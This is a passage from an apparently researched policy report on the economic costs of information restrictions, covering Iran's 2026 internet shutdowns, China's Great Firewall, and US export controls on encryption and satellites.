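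Payment records could give a better estimate, because they show what people spent. *Why Iran can't afford to shut down the internet forever* mentions a claim that online payments in Iran halved in the first two weeks of the 2022 protests. But the claim rests on a single source, and protests also keep people away from shops. Separating the effect of the shutdown from that of the protests would take payment data from similar towns with and without a shutdown.

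### Iran in 2026

In 2026 Iran imposed the longest national shutdown that NetBlocks had recorded in a connected society. The government first cut access on 8 January, during protests, for about 20 days. It cut access again on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked, and kept the country offline until late May. DW's *Iran turns internet back on, but old restrictions remain* (2026) puts the second blackout at 88 days. Connections fell to about 2% of their pre-war level, although a slow domestic network kept a few basic services running (SBS, *'An old move'*).

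Most estimates fall between $30 million and $40 million a day. A privacy researcher told Fox News that the COST estimate for the January blackout was $37.4 million. *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (Factnameh, 2026) reaches $40 million by taking 4% of a daily output of about $1 billion. Afshin Kolahi of Iran's Chamber of Commerce put direct losses at $30–40 million and total losses, including indirect ones, at $70–80 million, according to RFE/RL.

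The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kolahi attributed the direct figure to unnamed estimates, which may come from COST or something like it. Figures from the industry vary more. Iran Daily's *Shutdown shock* quotes Abbas Ashtiani, an official of a computer trade guild, as saying that losses of every kind came to at least $10–15 million a day. IntelliNews' *Iran's digital economy loses up to IRR7 quadrillion in 70 days* attributes $30–35 million to him.

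These figures give a rough range. The two blackouts lasted about 108 days, and Factnameh's daily output implies an economy of about $370 billion a year. The blackouts cost $1.1 billion (0.3% of a year's output) at Ashtiani's lowest figure, $4 billion (1.1%) at the COST rate, and $8.6 billion (2.3%) at Kolahi's highest figure. A loss of that last size would be comparable to a mild recession, but it would not by itself move a country far down the economic rankings.

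The war cost Iran far more than the shutdown did. Knox (2026), in *Iranian experts estimate economic losses from Operation Epic Fury at $280 billion*, reports losses equal to about three quarters of the country's annual output. According to ASL19 (2026), Kolahi thought the shutdown had cost more than the war's damage to infrastructure, and compared a day offline with the price of a bridge that American aircraft had destroyed, about $20 million. That comparison works for one bridge, but his broader claim is hard to reconcile with losses of $280 billion.

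Nobody can cleanly separate the shutdown's effect from the war's, because both began on the same day and hit the whole country, leaving no unaffected firms to compare with. Gulf News' *Internet blackout, sanctions and wartime disruption are crippling firms across sectors* cites an official estimate that up to three million jobs were affected, but the estimate covers the whole conflict.

The government's own behaviour is some evidence that the shutdown was harming the economy. In April, state-backed telecoms companies began to give selected businesses access to the global internet under a scheme called "Pro Internet". IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* found only small increases in traffic that it could link to the scheme. But after cutting off almost everyone, the government was now trying to reconnect businesses while keeping the public offline. This fits the models in which a ruler adjusts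 the level of restriction instead of choosing between open and closed. The economic harm was apparently serious enough for the government to relax the shutdown, though not to end it for several more weeks.

Iran could do this because the state controlled the cables and mobile networks. On 30 September a deputy communications minister said the state would have to cut off electricity instead of the internet in a crisis if Starlink, a satellite internet service, spread widely (Digital Impact Lab, 2026, *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*). Cutting the power would do much more harm. A restriction can therefore do more harm as it becomes harder to enforce, even if what the government wants to stop has not changed.

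### From a shutdown to a permanent block

An internet shutdown cuts off every online service at once, usually without warning. Losing one service for a day should cost no more than losing all of them that day, so the cost of a shutdown gives a rough ceiling on the immediate harm of a narrower restriction. But estimates of that cost vary widely, and for India they range from 0.03% to about 20% of a day's output.

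There is no such ceiling on harm that builds up slowly. Top10VPN assumes that the cost of a block fades within a year as users find substitutes, so output would fall only temporarily. Deloitte, by contrast, expected long or repeated disruptions to slow growth and do much more harm than short ones, because firms would settle for worse ways of working and fewer people would learn skills or start companies. Neither had data on a country where a restriction had lasted for years.

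Multiplying the daily cost of a shutdown by 365 does not reliably give the cost of a year offline. West calculated that a year without the internet would cost the United States $2.8 trillion, or 15% of its output, by assuming that the last day would do as much damage as the first. Over a year, some firms would reopen shops and call centres, which would lower the daily cost, while others would close for good or move abroad, which would raise it. The daily cost of a surprise blackout does not show which effect would be larger.

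Another problem is that governments order most shutdowns during protests, elections or wars, and rarely give businesses time to prepare. A firm that suddenly loses an AI service it relies on is in a similar position, but a firm that gets a year's notice of a ban can look for a replacement. Evidence on whether the cost of a lasting restriction rises or falls over time has to come from countries that have blocked selected services for many years in peacetime. China has done so for longer and on a larger scale than any other country.

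## Did the Great Firewall hold China back?

China has filtered foreign websites since around 2000, using a system outsiders call the Great Firewall. Three state-owned companies carry the traffic in and out of the country and block what the government tells them to. Often they tamper with the lookup that gives a browser a site's address, so the browser can't connect and shows an error. The authorities also throttled Google for a long time before blocking it, which made its search engine look slow and buggy.

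China built up its blocks over many years. Cory (2020) listed them for the US Senate in *Censorship as a Non-Tariff Barrier to Trade*, on behalf of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. China blocked YouTube, Facebook and Twitter in 2009, Instagram in 2014, WhatsApp in 2017 and Reddit in 2018. It rarely lifts a block, and usually extends it to any new service the blocked company launches.

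People can get around the firewall with a VPN, but most don't. In *Damocles’s Switchboard*, Sun (2024) reports that, as of 2018, only 5% of city residents said they had tried to. The state also makes exceptions for some people. Companies can rent approved private connections from the state telecoms firms, though a single slow line could cost $15,000 to $20,000. New York University's Shanghai campus can generally open sites that are blocked elsewhere in China. At Tsinghua University in Beijing, Schwarzman College, which an American financier endowed, gives its students a VPN, while other Tsinghua students get none. Sun's explanation is that foreign donors and universities can withhold money or invoke a contract, whereas Chinese researchers have little to bargain with.

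China has also backed down when a block threatened its own software industry. In January 2013 it blocked GitHub, the website where programmers around the world share code. Kai-Fu Lee, who had run Google's operations in China, wrote online that the block would cut Chinese programmers off from the world and make them less competitive. Users reposted the message more than 80,000 times, and the block ended after two days. Access to GitHub is often slow, but China has tolerated the site even though people use it to share tools for evading the firewall.

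Most studies of the firewall's economic effects measure what happened either when Google withdrew its search engine from mainland China in 2010 or when the state blocked much of the foreign web in 2014. In January 2010 Google, which had 37% of the Chinese search market that year, announced that it would stop censoring its Chinese search results. It then closed its mainland search site and sent users to its Hong Kong one. The service became less reliable and less popular, but people kept using it. In June 2014, just before the 25th anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings, China blocked nearly all of Google's services and many other foreign sites.

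### Who gained and who lost in 2014

Sun distinguishes three kinds of information that travel over the same connection. "Ideas", such as a call to join a protest, prompt political action. "Knowledge", such as a chemistry paper, helps people produce things. "Data" are records that firms feed into their algorithms, such as what people search for or where they drive. A censor who blocks a foreign search engine to stop ideas also blocks the chemistry paper, and the search records go to a Chinese company instead of an American one.

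Sun writes a country's output, *Y*, as

*Y = f(A(Kn), K, L, D)*

Here *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *D* is data. *A* is total factor productivity, meaning how much a country can make from given inputs, and it depends on knowledge, *Kn*. Internet control raises *D* for domestic firms, because people who can no longer use Google give their data to Baidu, the main Chinese search engine. It also lowers *Kn*, because researchers find less, give up looking, or never learn that a piece of work exists. The equation gives the direction of each effect but not its size, so it can't show whether the country gains or loses overall.

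Sun dated the tightening using data from GreatFire, an independent group that has used servers inside China since 2011 to test whether websites load. Almost 28,000 observations of the world's 100 most visited sites show a wave of blocking that began in early June 2014, covered almost all of the sites, and lasted until mid-2016 with one short break.

She then compared the revenue of listed Chinese firms in data-intensive industries with that of other Chinese firms. She identified these industries by how many of their firms' patents were in data-related classes. She matched each data-intensive firm with others that had similar assets, debts and revenue over the previous ten quarters, and followed both groups for ten quarters after the shock. By the end, the data-intensive firms had gained about 26% in revenue relative to the others. For the most data-intensive firms, including search portals,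 the gain was over 50%.

Several checks support this result. The two groups had moved together in the two years before the shock, and the gap wavered around the time the blocking eased. Sun also found that data-intensive firms lost ground for a few quarters after China unblocked many sites for the Beijing Olympics in the summer of 2008. That test is less convincing because the global financial crisis arrived in the same months and China's stimulus programme favoured builders and steelmakers.

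Chinese data-intensive firms did not gain on American ones, although Sun had also expected them to. She measured the change in the gap between data-intensive and other firms in China, then subtracted the change in the United States. The result would have been positive if the firewall had given Chinese firms an edge, but it was negative in her fuller models and indistinguishable from zero in the simplest ones. She infers that other forces, including the damage to Chinese research, more than offset the advantage in data.

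Some of the 26% gain may reflect a worldwide boom that would have reached China without the firewall. Data-intensive firms also pulled ahead of other firms in the United States, which had no firewall. The years after 2014 were good for such firms in many countries, as people moved their shopping, entertainment and payments onto smartphones, and China's mobile operators had just begun to offer 4G. Comparing Chinese firms with American ones removes the effect of such a boom, and the gain then disappears. The firewall plausibly helped companies like Baidu, since Google's share of web traffic fell to almost nothing by 2015 while Baidu's rose to around 80%. But 26% is probably too high an estimate of how much it helped data-intensive firms in general.

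Sun counted citations to articles from mainland China and the United States published between 2011 and 2020 in 31 disciplines. She measured how much each discipline depends on earlier literature by the number of references per page in its most cited articles. After the 2014 shock, citations to Chinese articles fell by nearly 10% more in disciplines that depend heavily on earlier literature than in those that do not, and by about 15% more in a different statistical model. Across all disciplines, citations to Chinese articles fell by 22% relative to citations to American articles.

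The 10% estimate is more trustworthy because it compares Chinese researchers with one another. The comparison with the United States also reflects anything else that changed in only one of the countries. For instance, China was publishing far more papers each year, and rapid expansion tends to bring in less experienced authors whose work attracts fewer citations. Sun limited this problem by comparing articles within the same journal, but probably didn't remove it. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality. If foreigners read less Chinese work because Chinese researchers had become harder to reach, citations would fall even if the work was just as good.

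### Inventors, firms and economists

Patents show a similar pattern. Zheng and Wang's *Shadow of the Great Firewall* (2020) also studied the 2014 block, comparing American patents filed by inventors living in China with those filed by inventors in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore who were working on similar technologies. After the block, the inventors in China drew on a narrower range of technologies, closer to what they already knew, and the economic value of their inventions fell. Most scientific papers and patents were still online, but Zheng and Wang argue that Google had helped people find and understand work in unfamiliar fields, as well as saving them time.

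Google's withdrawal from China in 2010 seems to have had a large effect on some companies. In *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation*, Kong, Lin and colleagues compared firms that had cited foreign patents before Google left with firms that had not. Those that had cited foreign patents produced fewer and less influential patents afterwards, and the effect lasted. It was stronger in industries where foreign technology dominated and in regions with their own web filters on top of the national one. The affected firms also cited fewer foreign patents, which is consistent with them finding less foreign work.

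The appendix to *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation* illustrates how this could happen. A Google search for an American patent number returned pages about the patent, but Baidu treated the same number as a parcel-tracking code on one occasion and as a sum of foreign currency on another. In a repeat of the main test with 2012 as the starting point, firms that had cited foreign patents had roughly 29% fewer patents and 38% fewer citations than the comparison suggests they would otherwise have had. For independent inventors, the shortfall in patents was only about 2%.

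These effects are differences between groups of firms, and Chinese patenting was changing fast. Many local governments paid firms to file patents during these years, which encouraged some firms with little interest in foreign technology to file many. This would widen the gap between the groups even if Google's departure had harmed nobody. Kong and colleagues compared firms within the same industry and province in each year, which should remove much of this problem.

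Hussinger and Palladini, in *Information accessibility and knowledge creation*, followed 1,141 academic economists at mainland universities and 1,004 in Hong Kong and Taiwan from 2007 to 2017. Academic economists need little equipment and publish mainly in journals. After 2010 the mainland economists published 28% less, counting a two-author paper as half a paper for each author, and their work received 30% fewer citations. The average loss was less than a tenth of a paper per person per year. The quarter whose earlier work had been cited most lost the most, nearly 40% of their output. Economists with foreign co-authors lost only 20%, which fits the idea that access to foreign work was the problem, since a colleague abroad could tell them about new work or send it to them.

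The timing is odd, though, because output fell in the first year after Google left, and economics papers usually take many months to get through review. Hussinger and Palladini suggest that authors took longer to finish revisions that required them to look up new literature. That may explain some delay, but output fell by more than a quarter, which is a lot to attribute to slower revisions. The gap also shrank over the following years, even though China blocked Google far more thoroughly in 2014. Perhaps the economists had found other ways to get what they needed by then, or perhaps something other than Google's departure caused part of the original fall. Either way, the loss looks more like a temporary drop in output than a permanent cut in its growth rate.

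There could still be a lasting loss that the study cannot detect. To compare the same people before and after 2010, Hussinger and Palladini had to leave out more than 39,000 authors who did not publish in both periods. The study therefore excludes economists who began their careers after Google left. If growing up behind the firewall makes people worse researchers, the harm would show up in this group.

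Google's departure affected investors as well as researchers. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2020) found in *Panda Games* that Chinese firms with foreign operations afterwards wrote more optimistic annual reports than purely domestic firms did, and that their share prices became less informative. Insiders used the optimism to sell shares at a higher price. When outsiders find it harder to check what a firm does abroad, some capital goes to the wrong firms, a loss that counts of patents or papers don't measure.

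### From researchers to the whole economy

These studies agree on the direction of the effect, but their estimates are a poor guide to its size across the Chinese economy because they cover the people and firms that were most exposed. Inventors who seek American patents and firms that cite foreign ones depend on foreign knowledge much more than a restaurant or a cement works does. Economists are unusual too, and researchers disagree about whether other fields lose more or less. Hussinger and Palladini think the natural sciences might lose even more, because their researchers also need to hear about new equipment. Sun's results suggest that fields that rely less on the literature, such as experimental ones, lose less.

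Much of China's growth also came through channels the firewall left open. Foreign companies built factories in China and trained people to run them, and Chinese firms bought foreign machines built on decades of research. Many students went abroad, and many of them came back. China restricted websites but traded heavily with the rest of the world, so it was never closed in the sense George Shultz meant when he warned the Soviet Union about the original dilemma.

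A rough calculation shows how large the loss could be. Suppose that research done in China adds one percentage point to the country's growth every year, and that the firewall cuts that contribution by 22%, the largest of Sun's estimates for research. China then grows 0.22 points more slowly each year, and after fifteen years its economy is about 3% smaller than it would have been. If research adds two points, the shortfall is about 6%. Either shortfall would amount to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. But the calculation assumes that a fall in citations means an equal fall in useful research, which nobody has shown.

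A loss of this size would be hard to see in China's record. The economy more than doubled between 2009 and 2019, and its growth rate varied by several percentage points for reasons unrelated to the internet. China's success therefore does not show that the firewall did no harm. As Sun notes, China caught up with the United States in the overall quality of its research, and it might have done better without the controls.

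The slowdown in China's growth, from over 10% in 2010 to about 6% in 2019, is not good evidence against the firewall either. Growth also slowed in Japan and South Korea as they got richer, and neither had a firewall. VoxChina's *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation* reports that Chinese patents became less innovative over time, that the number of breakthrough patents kept rising but at a declining rate, and that knowledge produced inside China came to matter more for the direction of Chinese innovation than knowledge from outside. Isolation could produce this pattern, but so could a country building up its own research base, as China did. Its share of American patents rose from 0.2% in 2000 to 7.2% in 2022.

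A decisive loss would have to be large enough to have changed China's rank. In 2024 China's output was about 64% of America's at market exchange rates. To match America by then, China would have needed roughly three extra percentage points of growth every year since 2009. None of the studies provides evidence of a loss close to that size. Adjusted for China's lower prices, its output overtook America's in the 2010s, with the firewall in place. The studies cover only a few years after each event, so they cannot rule out harm that builds up over a generation. But after more than two decades, any such harm has not been large enough to stop China rising to second place or, by the adjusted measure, first.

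China's position in AI also suggests that a state can censor the internet and still build AI close to the frontier. By late 2026 the best open-weight models came from Chinese developers, and they trailed the best American closed models by some months. This is weaker evidence about restrictions on AI itself, because the firewall left Chinese AI researchers with much of what they needed. They could read foreign papers, publish abroad and use the code on GitHub. If China had blocked those too, its developers might have fallen further behind.

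Sun suggests that generative AI could make internet control less harmful to innovation, because innovation may come to depend more on data, which the firewall gives to domestic firms, and less on knowledge, which it keeps out. She adds that models trained on more uniform data may produce less original results, but nobody has tested either idea.

### Did protection pay?

Some people think the firewall helped China's economy by keeping American competitors out while Chinese internet companies grew. ITIF holds a version of this view. ITIF's Cory told the Senate that censorship is mainly political but also shields Chinese firms, which can use the protected home market as a base for competing abroad.

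Cory estimated Google's lost revenue by multiplying Chinese search companies' total revenue each year by the share Google might have held. If Google had kept its 37% share, it would have earned $32.5 billion more between 2013 and 2019. If its share had grown as it did in South Korea, where Google also started well behind a local company, it would have earned $61.3 billion more. Cory also estimated that Amazon and Microsoft together lost $1.6 billion in cloud computing over 2017 and 2018. He acknowledges that nobody can know how the market would have divided, and that Chinese firms are strong competitors with or without the firewall.

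The South Korean scenario depends heavily on how one measures search engine use. Cory used page-view figures, which show Google overtaking Naver, the local search engine. A 2018 count of mobile users still put Naver ahead, by about 39% to 29%. By that measure, Google's potential gain in China would have been much smaller.

These sums matter to Google, but they are small relative to the Chinese economy. Over seven years, $32.5 billion is about 0.04% of China's output, and $61.3 billion is about 0.07%. China gained less than that, since most of the money would have moved from one search company to another. Chinese advertisers and users also lost something, because with Google gone, Baidu had less reason to improve its results or keep its prices down. If protection had a large benefit, it must have come from what the protected firms went on to build.

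American companies that remained in China describe milder problems. The US International Trade Commission surveyed American businesses active in China for *Foreign Censorship, Part 2* (2022), and 2,767 responded. Almost a quarter of the media and digital companies among them had experienced censorship or related measures, and over 40% of those had higher costs or lost revenue as a result. The survey left out companies that could not enter China. The Commission concluded from case studies that companies lose far more by being shut out than by complying with the censors.

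Chinese internet companies may not have needed the firewall. Baidu had about 60% of the search market while Google was still competing inside China. In South Korea, where the government did not block Google, Naver had 77% of searches in 2007, according to one source, and was still a major competitor a decade later. The local language and local habits protected both companies to some degree. The case that Chinese companies needed the firewall is stronger for social media, where people join the network their friends already use and a Chinese company might have struggled to displace an established Facebook. China also had other barriers, including limits on foreign ownership and a licensing system that kept foreign firms out of many online businesses, so unblocking Facebook's website would not by itself have opened the market.

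The state later reversed some of the firms' gains. Starting in 2020, it blocked the payments company Ant from selling shares to the public and investigated the ride-hailing company DiDi, which then left the New York Stock Exchange. Sun argues that the firewall helped cause this crackdown. The firewall had given the companies money and vast amounts of data about Chinese citizens, and when they tried to expand abroad, the government feared that foreigners would obtain the data. By her account, the crackdown cost Chinese firms trillions and erased any advantage they had gained from the firewall.

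The firewall can be politically attractive even if its economic benefits are small. A few large companies gain from it and can easily see that they do, while the losses fall on researchers and inventors across the country, who mostly can't tell what they would have discovered without it. For this reason, Sun thinks the dictator's dilemma exaggerates how much rulers worry about innovation. A ruler notices a threat to withdraw a $575 million gift, like the one behind Schwarzman College, much sooner than a slow decline in the quality of research.

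### What a smaller country can infer

Other governments have taken an interest in China's example. In Zimmerman's *Data flow's decisive role on the global stage*, an article about Sun's doctoral work, Sun said that many developing states were comparing ways to govern data. She feared that without international rules, democracies would be "at a disadvantage against autocracies", because internet controls brought concrete benefits to some industries. Her later finding that Chinese data-intensive firms did not gain on American ones makes such a disadvantage less likely.

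Even the benefit Sun found depends on a big home market. She limits her theory to countries with a large population and widespread internet access, because only they have enough users to supply domestic firms with data. A big market also helps cover the cost of developing online services. If a good search engine costs $1 billion a year to run and improve, however many people use it, and earns $10 a year from each user, it needs 100 million users to break even. China had nearly 800 million internet users in 2019. A country with five million users would bring in only $50 million a year, so firms would build a much worse search engine or none at all. People would then use the worse one or switch to another foreign service that the government had not yet blocked.

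The loss of knowledge does not shrink in the same way in a smaller country. A chemist there who cannot find a foreign paper is as badly off as one in China, and is less likely to have a colleague nearby who has done similar work. Small countries produce a small part of the world's research, so they depend more on foreign research. A small country that copied the firewall would therefore suffer most of the harm and get little of the benefit. Its government might still want the political control, but could not reasonably expect its economy to do as well as China's did.

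There is no exact size at which protection starts to work. South Korea, with about 50 million people, supported a successful search engine, Naver, without blocking foreign rivals, helped by its language and Naver's early start. A medium-sized country may already have a firm like this, or could share a market with its neighbours. But limited market size is a more severe problem for large AI models than for search engines, because training a leading model costs so much before it has any users.

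## What did controls on encryption and satellites cost the United States?

While China's Great Firewall restricts what comes into the country, the United States has more often restricted what its own companies may export. In the 1990s it did so in two industries that American firms led, encryption software and commercial satellites. Companies in both warned that they would permanently lose customers to foreign rivals.

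### Weak encryption for export

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, and an attacker with no better method can try every possible key. Each added bit doubles the number of keys to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values (2^40), and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

American intelligence agencies intercept foreign messages and wanted strong encryption to spread slowly, so the government classed most encryption software as a munition and required exporters to get a State Department licence. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study for Congress, describes a 1992 exemption for mass-market software. Companies could export it fairly freely if its keys had no more than 40 bits. The public keys that two computers use to agree on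 a secret key could have up to 512 bits, because such keys must be much longer to give similar protection. The committee found no technical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a 40-bit key in eight days, using one $83,000 computer that tested about 830,000 keys a second. The same machine would have taken about 2,700 years to test every 56-bit key.

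Companies could sell encryption of any strength inside the United States, but many also sold Americans the weak version they made for export. Writing a second version cost little, but marketing and supporting it for years was expensive, and about half of the industry's sales were abroad. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold a strong version in American shops and offered a weak one online, where foreigners could get it. Most Americans downloaded the weak one because it was easier to get. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, the Clinton administration used the export rules to influence what encryption was available at home, where it had no power to limit encryption directly.

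### The forecast losses

Most forecasts came from trade associations whose members wanted looser rules. The Software Publishers Association cited $160 million in known losses for 1993. In 1993, the Business Software Alliance said $6–9 billion of revenue was at risk. In 1995, the Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of computer companies, calculated that by 2000 its industry could have $3–6 billion a year at stake in encryption products and another $30–60 billion in the computer systems sold with them.

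In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, forecast that encryption controls would cost the United States at least $35 billion over five years (Gillogly (1998), in *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B*). Its upper estimate was $96 billion, or $140 billion if the government also introduced key escrow, under which someone would hold a copy of each key for the authorities (McCullagh (1998), in *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*). The forecast's main author called it the first systematic estimate from outside the high-tech industry (Gillogly (1998)).

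The estimates vary so much partly because they count different things. If a customer turns down a $1 million computer system because its encryption is weak, the seller loses $1 million, even if the encryption was a tiny part of the price. Revenue "at risk" also overstates likely losses, since many of those customers would buy anyway. The National Research Council could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. Its lowest figure was a few hundred million dollars a year, which it considered significant but too small to settle the policy debate.

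Even an accurate count of lost sales would overstate the harm to the economy, because the programmers who would have made those products can make something else. In 2000 the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* put the annual cost of all American export controls at between $500 million and $14 billion. It described any effect on long-run growth as far more uncertain.

Nobody can test the 1998 forecast directly, because it covered 1998 to 2002 and the government lifted most of the controls in 2000. But there is little sign that losses on that scale had begun. American companies still dominated the world market for operating systems, browsers and databases. A Stanford University student project cited the German firm Brokat as a rival that had grown because American companies could not compete with it in strong encryption. Brokat became insolvent in 2001, after the dot-com crash.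 The forecasts might have proved more accurate if the controls had stayed, since online shopping and banking, which need strong encryption, grew enormously over the next decade.

### How the controls ended

The National Research Council's committee recommended making products with 56-bit encryption easy to export, and raising the limit as computers improved (Tech Monitor). The government moved slowly in that direction. It transferred control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department in late 1996, and relaxed controls on 56-bit products in 1998. In September 1999 it announced that companies could export encryption of any key length to most customers after a technical review, except in countries it considered sponsors of terrorism (Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*). The new rules took effect in January 2000 and also let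 people post encryption source code online if they notified the government.

The courts also put pressure on the government. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it. Officials told him he needed a licence, and he sued on free-speech grounds. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for him, two to one. Judge Fletcher, writing for the majority, found that the rules worked as a "prepublication licensing scheme".

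The ruling was narrow, and the court stressed that not all software is expression, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). Judge Bright joined the majority because programmers use source code to communicate with one another, but saw merit in the dissenting judge's view that source code often isn't expressive (Internet Library). The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case with more judges, then sent the case back to a lower court after the government loosened the rules (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*). In 2000, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were lawful.

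Weak encryption remained in use after the controls ended, because many servers and browsers kept the old export settings to stay compatible with old software. In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. Someone who could intercept a connection could make a browser accept a 512-bit export key, then break the key in a few hours with about $100 of rented computing. More than a third of secure websites were vulnerable at first, including the public site of the National Security Agency. Two months later researchers disclosed Logjam, a similar attack on another way of agreeing on keys, which affected about 8% of the most popular secure sites. Nobody knows how much damage criminals or spies did with either attack. None of the forecasts had included this security weakness, which affected Americans as well as foreigners.

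### Satellites as munitions

In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite, Intelsat 708, crashed just after launch. Engineers from the American companies Loral and Hughes joined a review of the accident, and the Defense Department concluded that the engineers had very likely helped China find the fault. Rockets and ballistic missiles use similar technology, so this alarmed Congress, which moved commercial communications satellites and their parts to the State Department's munitions list from 15 March 1999. Everything on that list is subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

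This was largely a return to the old system. The United States had treated commercial satellites as munitions for most of the time since 1976, and had moved them to the more lenient Commerce Department list only in 1996 (Hoffner 2020, *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*).

Under ITAR, an American satellite maker had to go through the licensing system at every stage of a sale, from marketing to returns. The government rejected fewer than 1% of licence applications between 2003 and 2006, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007). Delays did more harm than rejections. An agreement to give a foreign customer technical help took more than three months on average to approve. European governments controlled satellites as ordinary commercial products, which made European suppliers look easier to deal with (Via Satellite, 2000).

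In 2002, the French company Alcatel began advertising an "ITAR-free" satellite, one without controlled American parts. Alcatel's market share rose from around 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004 (The Space Review). Some American companies told the Air Force Research Laboratory that the European Space Agency was directing its contractors to find suppliers outside the United States, and the agency also funded competing products. One result was a French star tracker (a device that works out which way a satellite is pointing) redesigned without American components.

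Some American firms did the same. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014), one large company said it ran a full production line in France to serve foreign customers. But only 19 of the 3,780 organizations surveyed reported moving production or research abroad because of the controls, while 336 reported avoiding exports of products that came under ITAR. A small firm said that customers in allied countries treated it as the "supplier of last choice".

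### The dispute over market share

The usual evidence of harm is the fall in the American share of global satellite manufacturing revenue, from 63% in 1996–98 to 42% in 2002–06. The Aerospace Industries Association, an industry lobby, put the low point at 30% and estimated that manufacturers lost $21 billion between 1999 and 2009 (AIA). That is about $1.9 billion a year, roughly the loss one would calculate by attributing the whole fall from 63% to 42% to the controls.

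Several other factors lowered the share. American companies had built large fleets of satellites for the phone companies Iridium and Globalstar in the late 1990s, and no similar orders followed. When the Air Force Research Laboratory counted only commercial satellites in geostationary orbit, which stay above one point on the equator, the American share of launches fell from 72% to 62%. The dot-com crash also badly hurt American satellite companies.

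Hoffner adds that the industry records revenue from a satellite at launch, often three or more years after the order. Customers had therefore ordered many of the satellites behind the 63% figure before 1996, when the stricter rules still applied. The American share was recovering by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, while satellites were still on the munitions list. Hoffner also disputes that the ITAR-free satellites succeeded. The State Department found that the best-selling model contained American parts whose suppliers had not obtained licences, and by 2013 its maker had abandoned the line.

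The recovery is weaker evidence than it looks because these revenue figures include government satellites. American agencies buy from American companies, so a few expensive military launches can raise the American share even while foreign customers are leaving. The geostationary figures avoid this problem. They show a ten-point fall, which is probably close to the most that the controls could have caused by 2006.

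Surveys of exporters suggest smaller losses. Companies told the Air Force Research Laboratory that ITAR had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006. That was about 17% of the industry's foreign sales in those years but only 1.4% of its total sales, because most of its customers were American. In the 2014 survey, companies reported losses of $988 million to $2 billion for 2009 to 2012. The companies had reason to exaggerate their losses. But the surveys also did not count the sales companies might have made from products they never developed, and 100 organizations said the controls had changed their research spending.

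Congress allowed the president to relax the rules in early 2013, and in 2014 commercial communications satellites and thousands of types of parts returned to the Commerce Department's list. Military satellites and sixteen sensitive technologies stayed on the munitions list. The ban on sales to China remained and still covered foreign satellites with American parts.

William Reinsch, who led a trade association, said in 2011 that the market share was "permanently lost" (Via Satellite's *Recovering From ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011)). After the reform, the number of American commercial satellites in orbit rose from 286 in 2016 to 4,741 in 2023 (Green (2025), in *Dual-Use Export Classifications*). This growth shows that fifteen years of strict controls had not ruined the country's ability to build satellites. It doesn't show that foreign buyers came back, because most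 of the satellites belong to SpaceX, which builds them for its own Starlink network.

### The losses as shares of output

The table compares the estimates with American national output in the same years.

| Estimate | Loss per year | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption controls, 1998–2002 (Economic Strategy Institute forecast) | $7–19 billion | 0.07–0.19% |
| Satellite controls, 1999–2009 (AIA) | $1.9 billion | about 0.02% |
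| Space export controls, 2003–06 (Air Force Research Laboratory) | $0.6 billion | 0.005% |
| Space export controls, 2009–12 (Bureau of Industry and Security) | $0.25–0.5 billion | 0.002–0.003% |
| All export controls, late 1990s (Congressional Research Service) | $0.5–14 billion | 0.005–0.15% |

Even the highest of these estimates is far too small to have changed America's economic rank. The satellite losses were serious for companies that depended on exports, but American satellite manufacturing had revenue of only about $4 billion a year in the mid-2000s. Encryption controls could have mattered more, because many other industries came to depend on encryption.

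### What determined the cost

The two industries differed most in foreign availability, meaning whether buyers could get an equivalent product from another country. Satellite buyers could get one from Alcatel, while the options for encryption buyers depended on the kind of product they wanted. By the mid-1990s the security company Trusted Information Systems had counted 450 foreign encryption products, and Wolfe (1998) argued in *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products* that they were as good as American ones. Most were separate programs that only encrypted data, however, and in 1996 the government found no foreign maker of general-purpose software, such as spreadsheets, with encryption built in. A business that wanted a spreadsheet with strong encryption could not buy one abroad, so the American seller often kept the sale and the customer got weak protection.

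A restriction can also lead other countries to produce substitutes, as it did when European agencies paid for them. The National Research Council feared the same would happen in software, where companies rarely switch products once they have built their operations around one. In 1999 the U.S. Senate considered a bill to let companies export strong encryption whenever foreign products of the same strength were generally available. Such a test limits the damage, but it relaxes the control only after a foreign rival has a product to sell.

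The lack of support from America's allies also mattered. European governments never treated commercial satellites as weapons, so the US controls sent business to Europe. In December 1998, Washington persuaded 33 countries to control mass-market encryption products with keys longer than 64 bits, but Germany's government endorsed strong encryption the following year.

The satellite rules were also very broad. One company turned down a Canadian order for magnets because it couldn't tell whether ITAR covered them. The encryption rules had useful exceptions, including one that let companies export strong encryption for banking, where a failure would have been most expensive. But vague rules still made companies cautious. Most sites that distributed Kerberos, a program for checking users' identities, removed its encryption code to avoid trouble, although the government generally allowed exports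 of software that only checked identities.

The government corrected the encryption rules in 2000, when online sales were only about 1% of American retail sales. The satellite rules lasted fifteen years, long enough for foreign customers and suppliers to plan around them.

### Published code and published weights

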